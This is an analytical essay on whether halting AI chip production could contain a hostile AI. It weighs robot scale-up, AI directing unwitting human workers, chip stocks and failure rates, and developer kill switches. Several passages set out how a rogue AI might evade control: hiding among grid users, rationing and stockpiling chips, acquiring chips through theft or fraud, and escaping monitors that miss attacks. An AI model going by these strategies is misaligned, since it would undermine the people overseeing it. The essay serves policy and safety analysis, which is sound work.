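Humanoid robot shipments are rising fast, though the counts conflict. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives about 22,000 for the first half of 2026, while *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's claim of over 40,000 from China alone. Counterpoint Research's figures, published in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, fit the lower count, with shipments above 38,000 for the first nine months of the year. Most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues, so it is weak evidence about whether the robots could repair a chipmaking machine. According to *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026), it is still unclear whether they can work reliably and cheaply enough.

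Even good robots would take years to build in sufficient numbers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. It then assumes that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that demand explodes. Factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. Current supplies of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would limit output to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Allowing for expansion, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

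Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running. If the true figure is 30 million and one robot can replace one worker, replacing them all at 10 million robots a year would take three years, so AI would depend on people until about 2033 even if robots became capable in 2027. This estimate is very rough. The date would be later if robots often broke down, and earlier if they helped build other robots, a possibility Denain and Rivière leave out of their figures. Still, the estimate suggests that AI would probably still need people a year or two after a breakthrough in software.

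### An AI that directs human workers

An AI that knew how to do a job could direct people to do it long before it had enough robots. In the debate, Cotra described unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI told them what to do, and asked whether a thousand of them might be enough to sustain a population of AI systems. Lee thought such a society would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace people affordably. But he thought it would take tens of millions of workers, because the work is spread all over the world, from fixing a machine at a mine in Chile to climbing a telephone pole. He also hoped that people would not tolerate such an arrangement.

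Cotra wants researchers to work out how many people AI needs and to track the number as it falls. Once the number reaches a few thousand or a few hundred, volunteers or coerced workers could be enough to support a takeover.

An AI that could direct unskilled workers would reduce skilled workers' leverage well before robots replaced them. Engineers can stop a fab today because few others know how to run it. If an AI had their knowledge and could guide untrained people through the work, engineers would only delay production by refusing to work. A government's power to close the plant would outlast the engineers' power to stop it by walking out, provided the government was still free to act.

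Chip workers have recently shown how much leverage they have. In 2026 Samsung's unions threatened strikes over bonuses, and the company agreed to share 10.5 percent of its operating profit with workers if profits passed certain thresholds. According to Saleem, each employee in the memory business is expected to receive about $400,000 for the year. Saleem presents the plan for unmanned fabs as a way to escape the unions' leverage. The workers won because Samsung needed them, but the threat ended when Samsung agreed to pay. A hostile AI with enough money, or with influence over an employer, could end a strike threat the same way.

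Lee expects people to notice if an AI tries to use them. In a discussion below an article in Understanding AI, he argued that an AI with a trillion dollars that wanted to build an army of robots would need permits for its factories, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Recruits would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. This argument is convincing for a secret weapons factory, but a hostile AI that wanted chips would not have to build anything suspicious, because the fabs are already built and staffed. One of Lee's readers pointed out that workers in an Amazon warehouse follow a computer's instructions about what to pack, so they could fill a rogue AI's orders without knowing it.

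The same problem affects AI Impacts' reply that an AI would have to persuade or enslave everyone with the relevant skills. If those people didn't know they were working for an AI, their ordinary wages would be enough to keep them working.

### Survival and control

The dependence argument is a much stronger reason to think AI could not safely kill everyone early than to think people could use AI's dependence to regain control. Cotra herself thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still needing people for key physical tasks. The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that an AI could rule the world without robots by enslaving people, and would need its own infrastructure only if it wanted a world without people.

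To regain control, people would have to recognize the takeover while someone with authority over the fabs was still free to act. They would then have to hold out for longer than the AI could manage on its existing chips. Withholding chips would be easier to sustain than withholding other things AI needs, such as electricity. People depend on the grid at least as much as AI does, so a long shutdown would hurt them badly, but they can live without new AI chips for some time. However, a halt in chip production would take much longer to have any effect.

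A hostile AI that understood its position would have good reason to cooperate until it no longer needed people. Meanwhile, companies would keep automating the remaining work for commercial reasons. Lee therefore recommends not giving AI control of weapons and other key infrastructure. One of his readers goes further and suggests banning robots dexterous enough to maintain computers, since inspectors could check a robot's dexterity more easily than its internet connection. Binder doubts that such a ban would last, because a country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer than its neighbors within a few years, and some country would eventually allow them.

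## The case that a halt would come too late

Skeptics of a halt argue that closing chip factories would be useless even if AI needs humans to run them for years. They argue that a hostile AI could do all it needed on existing chips and make those chips last, and that one side would probably have won before a shortage of new ones mattered.

### Enough chips already

A frontier model that took as many as 100,000 processors to train can run on only a few. Barnett, writing about prevention, uses this difference to argue that governments should stop anyone from training a dangerous model, because containing one after training would mean policing every cluster big enough to run it. In a takeover, somebody has already trained the model, so the number of processors needed to run it matters more.

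How many chips it takes to run a model depends largely on memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so thirteen of them can just hold a terabyte of weights, and sixteen leave some room for the data the model is working on. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would do. At sixteen chips per copy, the world's stock in January 2026 could have run almost a million copies:

15,000,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 940,000

Each copy can work on many tasks at once. One percent of the stock would be enough to run more than 9,000 copies or to repeat a training run on 100,000 chips. These figures are rough because H100-equivalents don't measure memory.

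A hostile AI would still need access to those chips. Companies own them, use them for other work and keep most of them in a fairly small number of large data centers. The AI would have to be running on them already, or rent or steal time on them. Nobody knows how many copies of itself it would need for a takeover. If a few thousand are enough, new chips hardly matter, but if it needs tens of millions, it needs the fabs to keep making chips.

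Barnett also mentions that "reasoning" models become more capable when they run for longer, so the same model could be more dangerous with more chips. That strengthens the case for a halt, since the number of existing chips would then limit how well AI systems think as well as how many copies exist.

### Making old chips last

The second part of the skeptics' case, about whether an AI could survive without people, often starts from an extreme thought experiment. Every human dies at once, and everything else stays where it was. A very intelligent AI is left running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from nearby houses, and later from data centers. Each added chip can run more of the AI, and when one robot breaks, another repairs it.

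Such an AI would inherit all the chips already installed, along with new ones in warehouses and on ships. Since it could not replace them, it would have good reason to keep them free of dust and run them cooler than the manufacturer recommends. It could also leave most of them switched off as spares. People who make this argument believe that chips can last for decades, especially when idle, which would give the AI that long to work out how to make new ones. It might not need to copy today's fabs, which companies have designed to be cheap to run rather than simple to build. An AI with no competitors could use existing methods of printing chips that are too slow to make commercial sense.

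The usual objection is that without people the grid would probably fail within days or weeks, long before the chips did. Solar panels solve this only on a small scale. Sixteen H100s in their servers draw about 20 kilowatts at full load, roughly the average year-round output of the panels on twenty houses. One copy of the AI could run on that, but a million copies would need the panels of twenty million houses, as well as batteries for the night.

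The thought experiment is a poor model of a suspected takeover because it removes the people. People could lock up spare chips, guard warehouses and notice robots taking solar panels off their roofs. But they would also keep the power stations running for their own use, which would solve the hostile AI's hardest problem. An AI that hid among ordinary users of the grid could ration and stockpile chips without having to scavenge. How long it could last would then depend mainly on how often chips fail.

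### The shortage may arrive after the fight

A halt takes time to have any effect. Suppose that the stock would otherwise go on tripling every year, and ignore breakdowns. The shortfall, meaning how much less computing power the world has than it would have had without a halt, is then

shortfall = 1 − 1 / 3^(t − d)

where t is the number of years since the halt began and d is the delay before deliveries stop. If governments closed the fabs but let packaging continue, d would be about ten weeks, on Epoch AI's estimate.

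| Time since the halt | Shortfall if deliveries stop at once | Shortfall if deliveries continue for ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 9% | None |
| Three months | 24% | 6% |
| Six months | 42% | 29% |
| One year | 67% | 59% |

Halting chip production would do little to stop a hostile AI that could win within three months. One might expect a contest that short because software can copy itself in hours and act in many places at once, and an AI that people have discovered has good reason to finish before they organize. But nobody has seen such a contest, so any estimate of its length is a guess.

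A takeover could also be slow. Stalin, for example, gained control of the Soviet Union over several years by using the office of General Secretary to promote loyalists and by dropping his allies one after another. A halt would have plenty of time to work against an AI that took power this way, but the takeover would look like ordinary politics and business for most of that time, and its success might depend little on the number of chips. A halt is therefore most useful against a slow takeover that people detect early. It could also matter after a quick fight that neither side won outright.

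### Falling computing needs

Even a fixed stock of chips becomes more useful as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so the threefold figure behind the draft treaty is at the bottom of the range. If training time stayed the same, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need fewer than 100 in a little over six years at the slow rate, or in about twenty months at the fast one. Intelligence services would struggle to find a cluster that small. Barnett thinks controls on computing would probably become infeasible at some point, for example if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

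The higher estimates also weaken the earlier calculation that a halt would halve the speed of AI progress. If algorithms contribute a sixtyfold gain each year rather than threefold, progress without new chips would continue at almost 80 percent of its former speed. The wide range of estimates mostly shows how hard the rate of algorithmic progress is to measure, and a shortage of chips for experiments would probably lower that rate. In a takeover, though, the AI could do the research itself, so banning human researchers from publishing would not restrain it.

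### Faster ways to stop a running AI

If time is the main objection to closing fabs, governments should compare it with measures that act on AI already running.

| Measure | Time to effect | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer halts its own models | Under a minute after a decision, in the best case | The developer's own systems | Lost research or service |
| Operators power down data centers | Probably minutes to hours if they cooperate, much longer if a court must order it | Sites that officials can identify | All other work there stops |
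| Internet shutdown | Uncertain, because the practical barriers are so great | Worldwide in theory, incomplete in practice | Severe disruption of essential services |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Immediate once launched | Very wide, with unpredictable damage to computers | Damage to power grids and a risk of nuclear war |
| Specialized AI | Unknown | Possibly wherever the rogue AI has spread | The new AI could get out of control |
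| Production halt | Months | New chips only | Mostly economic, and growing with time |

Developers have the fastest option. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that tracks the work its models do across its research computers. It can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the mechanism. Monitoring models follow the reasoning and actions of the models under study and send the job's identifier to Control Room when they find a serious problem. The next time the job requests output, the server finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses. Stopping the output can take up to 35 seconds because servers store permissions briefly before checking them again. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers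 refuse every such request until it is working again.

The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, and the company has separate arrangements for taking its public services offline. Neither can reach a copy that has escaped to someone else's computers.

Deciding to stop a model takes longer than stopping it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI staff who receive an alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and must otherwise pause the activity. Halt systems can also fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown did not work in September, and a run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

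Detection is the weaker step. Axios also describes a test in which Anthropic, another leading developer, made 40 simulated attacks and ran its monitoring on them ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. A 35-second halt or the closure of fabs is of little use against an AI that nobody has noticed.

Jeff Colgan, a political scientist at Brown University, and three coauthors examined what would happen if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an AI by cutting off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) calls a grid cutoff a weak backstop at best and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could carry one out quickly within the law. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They would also have to find the machines. Even then, cutting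 off the grid might not be enough, because backup generators and batteries kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their connection.

Governments can't always count on being able to disconnect an AI first and consider closing chip factories later, but that doesn't make closing the factories more attractive as an emergency measure. A government without the legal power to disconnect one building may also lack the power to close a chip factory, and most of the leading factories are in Taiwan. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would do it. Much of the writing on chip halts has the same problem.

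### RAND's three extreme options

Neither a developer's halt system nor a power cut is likely to be enough against an AI that has spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the American research organization RAND, looks at what the United States might do by itself at short notice. The paper considers AI that is already out of control and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

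One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, creating an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power systems on the ground. Vermeer finds the effect on computers very uncertain, partly because buildings shield what is inside them. Damage to the power grid is more likely, and it could hurt people's ability to fight back more than it hurt the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

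Shutting down the internet could slow a rogue AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. But the internet has redundant routes in many countries, so a complete shutdown is unlikely to succeed, and even a partial one would disrupt essential services. The third option is to release specialized AI that hunts for the rogue one. This could be more precise, but the technology is speculative and might create a second AI that nobody controls.

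Vermeer concludes that none of the existing options is likely to be reliable, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing the situation matters most. Closing fabs may have an advantage over those options because it does not risk nuclear war, but it would harm the AI in Vermeer's scenario much less than it would harm today's systems. Vermeer assumes an AI that can survive and function without human maintainers, which would make it close to self-sufficient and less dependent on factories that people run.

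Other work at RAND supports the advice to plan early. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which players acted as senior American security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players stressed the need to have response plans and capabilities in place before a crisis. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) advises developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures. A production halt is neither rapid nor flexible, so the case for it has to depend on what it would achieve after the first response.

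### Closing fabs as a second stage

Supporters of a halt can reply that closing fabs would be a second stage, after faster measures had shut down most of the hostile AI. The closures would keep surviving copies from rebuilding while people searched for them. On this view, it matters less that a halt takes months to have an effect, because the search could last for years.

The reply is stronger than the original proposal, and Barnett's analysis of prevention gives it some support. He judges that tracking new chips from a few factories is considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. A halt would leave no new chips to track, so investigators could concentrate on finding the ones already sold.

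This does not answer the skeptics' first point, however, because a surviving copy of the AI needs only a few chips to run and already has them. Closing fabs would limit how far the copy could grow, but people would still have to find it.

Governments might also get most of the benefit without closing any fabs. They could send all new chips to guarded data centers, as inspectors would under the draft treaty. Or they could change the chips. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that work only with a valid license. Officials could disable such a chip anywhere by refusing to renew its license. Current versions of the technology would need strengthening against determined attackers. Only new chips would have it, so this plan depends on fabs that keep running. Closing the fabs makes more sense if people fear that the AI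 could corrupt the licensing system, the inspectors' records or the companies.

The second stage, closing the fabs, is also hard to time. If governments wait to see whether the shutdown has worked, customers will have received months of new chips, and the AI may have obtained some of them. But closing the fabs on the first day may prove unnecessary. Since owners can restart an intact fab, an early production halt with a review date seems easier to defend than early destruction.

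### What a halt would add in three situations

In the first case, the AI is confined to known data centers. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most wanted in a similar case, where a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that officials can identify. If the operators cooperate, they can stop the AI long before a halt has any effect. If they refuse, officials could try to block deliveries to those sites, which would limit the AI's growth nearly as much as closing every fab and would cost far less.

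After a successful shutdown, the main danger would come from chips that are switched off but still intact. Anyone who turned them back on could revive the AI if a copy of its weights survived, and Barnett says nobody yet knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Ordinary training leaves many copies on many machines. With 15 million H100-equivalents idle, guarding the old chips would be more urgent than preventing new ones. Halting production would help only if governments had destroyed the old chips or could guard them securely.

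Halting chip production would help most if the AI had spread across many small machines. Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on clusters too small to monitor, and no quick measure would be certain to reach them all. People would then face a long search, and they would make progress only if they found chips faster than the AI acquired them.

An invented example shows how much new supply could matter. Suppose the surviving AI has 150,000 H100-equivalents, one percent of the January stock, and investigators find a fifth of its chips each year. Fabs add 10 million a year, as they did in the year to January 2026, and the AI obtains one percent of them through theft, fraud or paid helpers. Ignoring breakdowns, after one year it has

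150,000 × 0.8 + 100,000 = 220,000

and it goes on growing toward 500,000, the point at which investigators remove as many chips as the AI gains. If the fabs are closed, it has 120,000 after one year and about 49,000 after five. The same search fails while the fabs are running and slowly succeeds when they are not.

The example leaves out a large loophole, which is that the AI could buy or steal used chips from the many already in circulation. A halt would therefore need controls on secondhand sales as well. If the AI could run on gaming computers, halting production of AI chips alone would leave it a steady supply of consumer graphics cards, and governments would have to consider halting all advanced chips. Progress in training across machines in different places would make the problem worse by letting many small clusters do work that now requires a large one.

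A state might instead protect the AI, because its leaders believe they control it or depend on it too heavily to give it up. Other governments could not order that state's data centers to close, and setting off an electromagnetic pulse over a nuclear-armed country would risk the retaliation that Vermeer fears. Cutting off new chips would be one of the few forms of pressure left short of war.

How much pressure a halt put on a state would depend on where that state gets its chips. A country that imports all of them could not add computing power once its suppliers stopped selling. But export controls could achieve most of this while everyone else continued to receive chips, including those using trustworthy AI to defend themselves. A worldwide halt would add protection against smuggling, but it would also stop the defenders from adding computing power. If a state with its own fabs, such as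 China, refused to join, the halt could backfire by letting that state catch up.

Barnett warns that states expecting a ban on advanced AI development might stockpile chips beforehand and keep military data centers out of any tracking scheme. Open discussion of a future halt could also lead states to stockpile chips secretly before it began. As a last resort, he proposes that rivals who do not trust other forms of monitoring switch off their AI chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. A state protecting an AI would presumably refuse, and the others could then only deny it new chips and wait for its stockpile to stop working.

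## How fast the world's AI computing power would shrink

A stockpile of AI chips could take decades to stop working. Good data are scarce because large AI data centers have existed for only a few years. Quoted lifespans range from one year to more than eight, in large part because people use "lifespan" to mean different things.

### Physical, economic and accounting life

A chip's physical life ends when it stops working for good, but its economic life usually ends sooner, when the owner would earn more by giving its space and electricity to a newer chip. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* gives the example of Nvidia's B100, which supposedly draws twice as much power as the older A100 but does five times as much work. A company that cannot get more electricity would get two and a half times as much computing from B100s, so it might throw out working A100s.

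Accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads a chip's price in its accounts, often five or six. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), argues that this is too long, because a chip may be competitive at the frontier for only a year or two. Nvidia replies that a chip no longer suited to training can still run finished models, and later do general scientific computing. The Princeton note argues that there are probably too few buyers for this. Its main evidence is the price of renting an H100, which fell from over $8 an hour to about $2.10 in December 2025. Renting an A100 cost $1.35 an hour, and the note says that both prices barely covered running costs.

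Rental prices have since gone up, rising about 30 percent by May 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic had also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a data center that opened in 2024, and part of its successor. Older chips evidently attract customers when computing power is scarce, and a production halt would make it much scarcer.

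Owners retire working chips because better ones are on sale, so a halt in production would lengthen chips' economic life. Owners would keep old chips for as long as they earned more than they cost to run, and some would bring retired ones back from storage. Whether a chip is depreciated over two years or six matters to investors, but it is almost no help to a government estimating how long a hostile AI could keep computing.

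### "Three years at most"

A widely repeated claim is that AI chips last "three years at most" under heavy use. If they physically wore out that fast, halting chip production today would leave almost none running by the end of 2029.

Goedecke traced the claim to a social media post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor, which the news site Tom's Hardware then reported. The post quoted an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google. The quotation looks like part of an interview by Tegus, a company that pays insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer technical questions. Goedecke points out that people in that position have a reason to sound sure. The architect also qualified the claim with "I think" and gave no figure for how many chips Google replaces. In some later versions, the figure fell to one or two years, with three as the best case.

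Google, however, has said that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization. In February 2026 the chief executive of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Both companies sell computing time, so they benefit if customers think their hardware is durable. Neither company said how many individual chips it had replaced, and Goedecke suggests that AWS could have a store of unused A100s to swap in. But if even some of these chips are as old as the companies say, three years cannot be the maximum lifespan.

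Epoch AI assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years when it estimates how many Nvidia chips are in use. That range seems to fit how long chips are economical to run better than how long they physically last, since large cloud companies still rent out chips of that age.

### What the failure records count

The failure rate that people most often quote for AI chips, about 9 percent a year, comes from Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models. Meta trained the largest of them on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, unexpected problems interrupted the work 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta blamed faulty GPUs for 148 of the interruptions and the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory for another 72. Scaling those 220 up to a year gives

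220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

The 9 percent figure counts interruptions, not chips that failed permanently. When thousands of chips train one model together, a fault in any of them can stop the whole job. The faulty chip may work again after a restart, and one bad chip can cause several interruptions, so 9 percent is probably too high for chips in their first few years. Meta did not say how many of its chips were beyond repair, and 54 days is too short to show what happens as chips get old.

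Treating every fault as a dead chip can be misleading, as a second Meta study from 2024 shows. It covered two research clusters of A100s over eleven months. The larger one had 6.5 server failures per thousand days of server operation, and the smaller one had 2.3. Each server held eight chips, so if every failure had destroyed one, the larger cluster would have lost about 30 percent of its chips in a year. But many of the faults had nothing to do with the GPUs. The failure rates also differed almost threefold even though the same company ran both clusters with the same kind of chip, so a rate measured in one cluster may not apply to another.

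*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 855 days of error records from Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs, including A100s and H100s. The most vulnerable component was a small processor inside the GPU that takes over some control tasks from the server. Over 99 percent of its errors left the GPU unusable until the server was restarted. In one case the recovery took 23 hours, mostly because the staff first let other jobs on the server finish. Errors in the links between GPUs occurred somewhere in the machine every 6.9 hours on average, and a third of the affected jobs still finished.

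The Delta study also explains one way chips can wear out. A GPU's memory has spare rows, which the GPU substitutes for rows that go bad. Once the spares for one part of the memory are gone, the GPU can't replace any more bad rows there. Delta's staff replaced GPUs that kept reporting this problem, but the study counts errors rather than replacements, so it gives no rate of permanent failure. Each GPU server was available 99.5 percent of the time. Delta's chips were also used less heavily than those at an AI company, since its A100s were busy only about half the time and its H100s only about a fifth.

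The best evidence on permanent failure comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran more than 18,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2012 to 2019. Its GPUs sat in stacked cages, with cold air blowing in from below. According to Goedecke's reading of the published survival curves, more than 95 percent of the GPUs in the bottom cage were still working after three years. After six years, more than 90 percent were still working in that cage's coolest positions and more than 60 percent in its warmest. This is equivalent to a constant failure rate of less than 2 percent a year in the coolest positions and about 8 percent in the warmest.

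Goedecke leaves out the upper cages, which did worse, because badly cooled GPUs are a poor guide to how long a GPU can last. Leaving them out overstates how long the world's stock would last, since some data centers cool their chips badly. Titan's chips also drew far less power than today's, and its engineers replaced some GPUs before they failed, though the study of the machine tried to correct for those replacements. Goedecke also mentions a comment on Hacker News, an online forum, about a university cluster that lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years, or under 4 percent a year. The comment is only an anecdote, but that rate falls within Titan's range.

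A permanent failure rate of 2 to 9 percent a year therefore seems plausible for maintained chips. The low end is based on old evidence, and the high end on evidence that measures something other than permanent failures. Companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft must know the figure for their own chips, and a government seriously considering a halt could ask them for it.

### How many chips there are now

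Epoch AI's January 2026 figure of more than 15 million H100-equivalents is badly out of date. By May it had raised its estimate to about 20 million sold by the end of 2025, and the total has grown a great deal since then.

The world's AI computing capacity is still growing very fast, though more slowly than it was. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts average growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year. Jason Li's more recent *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts growth at 2.6-fold a year. The average since 2022 includes the rush of 2023, when the capacity that companies added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. These quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). It also reports some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically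 significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

Two rough calculations give a current total of about 50 million H100-equivalents. If the stock grows 2.6-fold during 2026, it will go from 20 million to 52 million. Alternatively, companies added about 13 million in 2025, when the stock tripled, and adding 2.5 times as many in 2026 would bring another 33 million, for a total of 53 million. These totals are plausible given what single suppliers now ship. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU hardware in one quarter of 2026, a tenth of what the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

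Epoch AI does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but this hardly affects the total because most of the stock is so new. If the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year, then 91 percent of its computing power is less than two years old:

1 − 1 / 3.3² ≈ 91%

The age of the existing chips matters a great deal for a production halt, because governments would be waiting for them to wear out, and most would have only just gone into service.

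### Running the stock down

If a halt stopped all deliveries at once, the share of chips still working after t years, at a failure rate of f, would be

(1 − f)^t

If 9 percent of chips failed each year, three-quarters of the stock would remain after three years, and losing half would take more than seven years. At 2 percent a year, losing half would take 34 years. These figures assume that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. The opposite assumption is that every chip works perfectly until a certain age and then fails. The table shows both patterns. Its last two columns assume that the stock was growing 3.3-fold a year before the halt.

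| Years after the halt | 2% fail each year | 9% fail each year | All fail at age five | All fail at age three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% left | 91% left | 99% left | 93% left |
| 2 | 96% | 83% | 97% | 72% |
| 3 | 94% | 75% | 91% | None |
| 4 | 92% | 69% | 70% | None |
| 5 | 90% | 62% | None | None |
| 7 | 87% | 52% | None | None |

If every chip failed at exactly five years old, the first three years of a halt would eliminate only the chips that were at least two years old when it began, about 9 percent of the stock. The loss would reach only 30 percent after four years, then 100 percent after five. With growth of 2.6-fold a year instead, the stock would be slightly older and about 14 percent would be gone after three years.

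Even if the anonymous architect were right that chips fail at three years old, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power would still be working two years into a halt. The dispute over chip lifespans therefore matters mainly for halts longer than two years. A five-year halt would reduce computing power a great deal if chips failed at three or five years old, but not much if a steady few percent failed each year.

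Waiting for chips to fail would take decades to bring the stock down to a safe level. At a loss of 9 percent a year, 15 million H100-equivalents would take about 53 years to fall to 100,000, roughly the number that a large training run uses. Starting from 50 million, it would take 66 years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Without new chips, a world stock of 50 million would take 36 years to shrink to that level. The actual times would presumably be much shorter, because most chips would wear out sooner than a constant 9 percent loss implies. But a halt that relied on breakdowns to make AI harmless would still have to last longer than the governments that ordered it.

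### Growth denied and capacity lost

A halt affects growth much more quickly. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the stock one year after a halt would be 38 percent of what it would otherwise have been, slightly more than the third implied by tripling. Almost all of the shortfall would be chips that were never made. With a starting stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, failures at 9 percent would remove 4.5 million in the first year, while the halt would prevent the addition of 80 million. A government deciding whether a halt was worthwhile could therefore nearly ignore breakdowns for the first year or two.

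A halt in chip production may limit AI that is already running more than measures of raw computing power indicate. Jason Li finds that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If that growth would otherwise have continued, a one-year halt would leave this capacity at 22 percent of what it would have been, though better software would narrow the gap.

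### Chips already on the way

The world's AI computing power would not start shrinking as soon as chip factories stopped, because many chips already sold are not yet in use. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. The higher figure is based on a three-month delay between sale and use, and the lower one on a six-month delay. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in 2025 that it took about three months to install them, and later said it took weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale well before the chip reaches a data center, for example when a server maker buys it.

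If companies kept installing chips after the fabs closed, the AI computing power in use would rise by a quarter to two-thirds before it began to fall. At a loss of 9 percent a year, it would then take two and a half to five and a half years to return to its level on the day of the halt. Chips still in packaging lines would lengthen that time.

The backlog of uninstalled chips may be bigger than Epoch AI assumes. In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, Zitron (2026), a persistent critic of the AI industry, argues that Nvidia's customers buy chips years before they can install them, and that most of the GPUs in the AI build-out are now in storage. Zitron bases much of the argument on Microsoft. An investigation with the *Guardian* found that it had about 2.2 million AI chips, which Zitron estimates account for around two gigawatts of data-center capacity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella,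 has also spoken of chips "sitting in inventory" because the company had nowhere to plug them in.

Zitron's evidence shows that Microsoft had trouble finding places for its chips, but it is not enough to establish that most of the world's chips are idle. If he is right, closing the fabs would do even less in the short run, because companies could keep expanding for years with chips they have already stored. A government would get faster results by stopping installation. Chips in a warehouse have no power, networking or cooling, so officials could seize them without interrupting anyone's service. If a halt left these chips alone, installing them would be the easiest way for a hostile AI to grow.

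### Wear, salvage and gentler use

Real chips probably fit neither pattern in the table exactly. Some fail early because of manufacturing defects, most then run for years with few problems, and failures become more common as the parts wear out. Since the stock is so young, that increase would come late, so the decline might be slower than 9 percent a year at first and faster after five or six years.

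Chips would also wear out at different ages, and the longest-lived ones matter most in a takeover. If only one in a hundred of today's chips still worked after fifteen years, 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain. Losing 99 percent of its chips would put a company out of business, but a hostile AI could still run thousands of copies of itself on the chips that were left.

Titan's record supports the skeptics' idea that a hostile AI could make chips last by running them cool. GPUs in the warmest positions of the bottom cage failed up to about five times as fast as those in the coolest. If chips wear out mainly through use, keeping half of them switched off would make the supply last roughly twice as long. But running chips gently and holding some back both reduce the computing power available at any moment. A halt would force a hostile AI to choose between using its chips hard now and having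 them later, and in a struggle for control it might have to use them hard.

Salvage would slow the decline further. A broken server usually contains working chips, and a broken GPU may need only a new circuit board or power component. Today, repairing them is often not worth a technician's time, because a new chip is faster and comes with a warranty. With no new chips to buy, repair shops could charge a lot, and owners would search their storerooms for hardware they had written off years before.

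### Spare parts and technicians

All of these failure rates come from clusters where people were fixing things. If the technicians stayed away, computing power could fall much faster than the chips themselves failed. Suppose that 9 percent of chips fail in a year and that an eight-chip server becomes useless as soon as one of its chips fails. The share of servers still working after a year would be

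0.91^8 ≈ 47%

With technicians, the loss would be close to 9 percent even if no new chips arrived, because they could use good chips from broken servers to repair others. Without technicians, it could be as high as 53 percent. The actual loss would probably fall between the two, since software can often keep using a server's other seven chips when one fails.

Other parts fail too. During the Llama 3 run, Meta traced 35 interruptions to network switches and cables, three to power supplies and three to solid-state drives, compared with 220 to GPUs and their memory. But Meta counted only faults that stopped the job. Servers usually have more than one power supply, so the first failure does no harm if somebody replaces the broken unit before another fails. If nobody does, the second failure takes all eight of the server's chips out of service.

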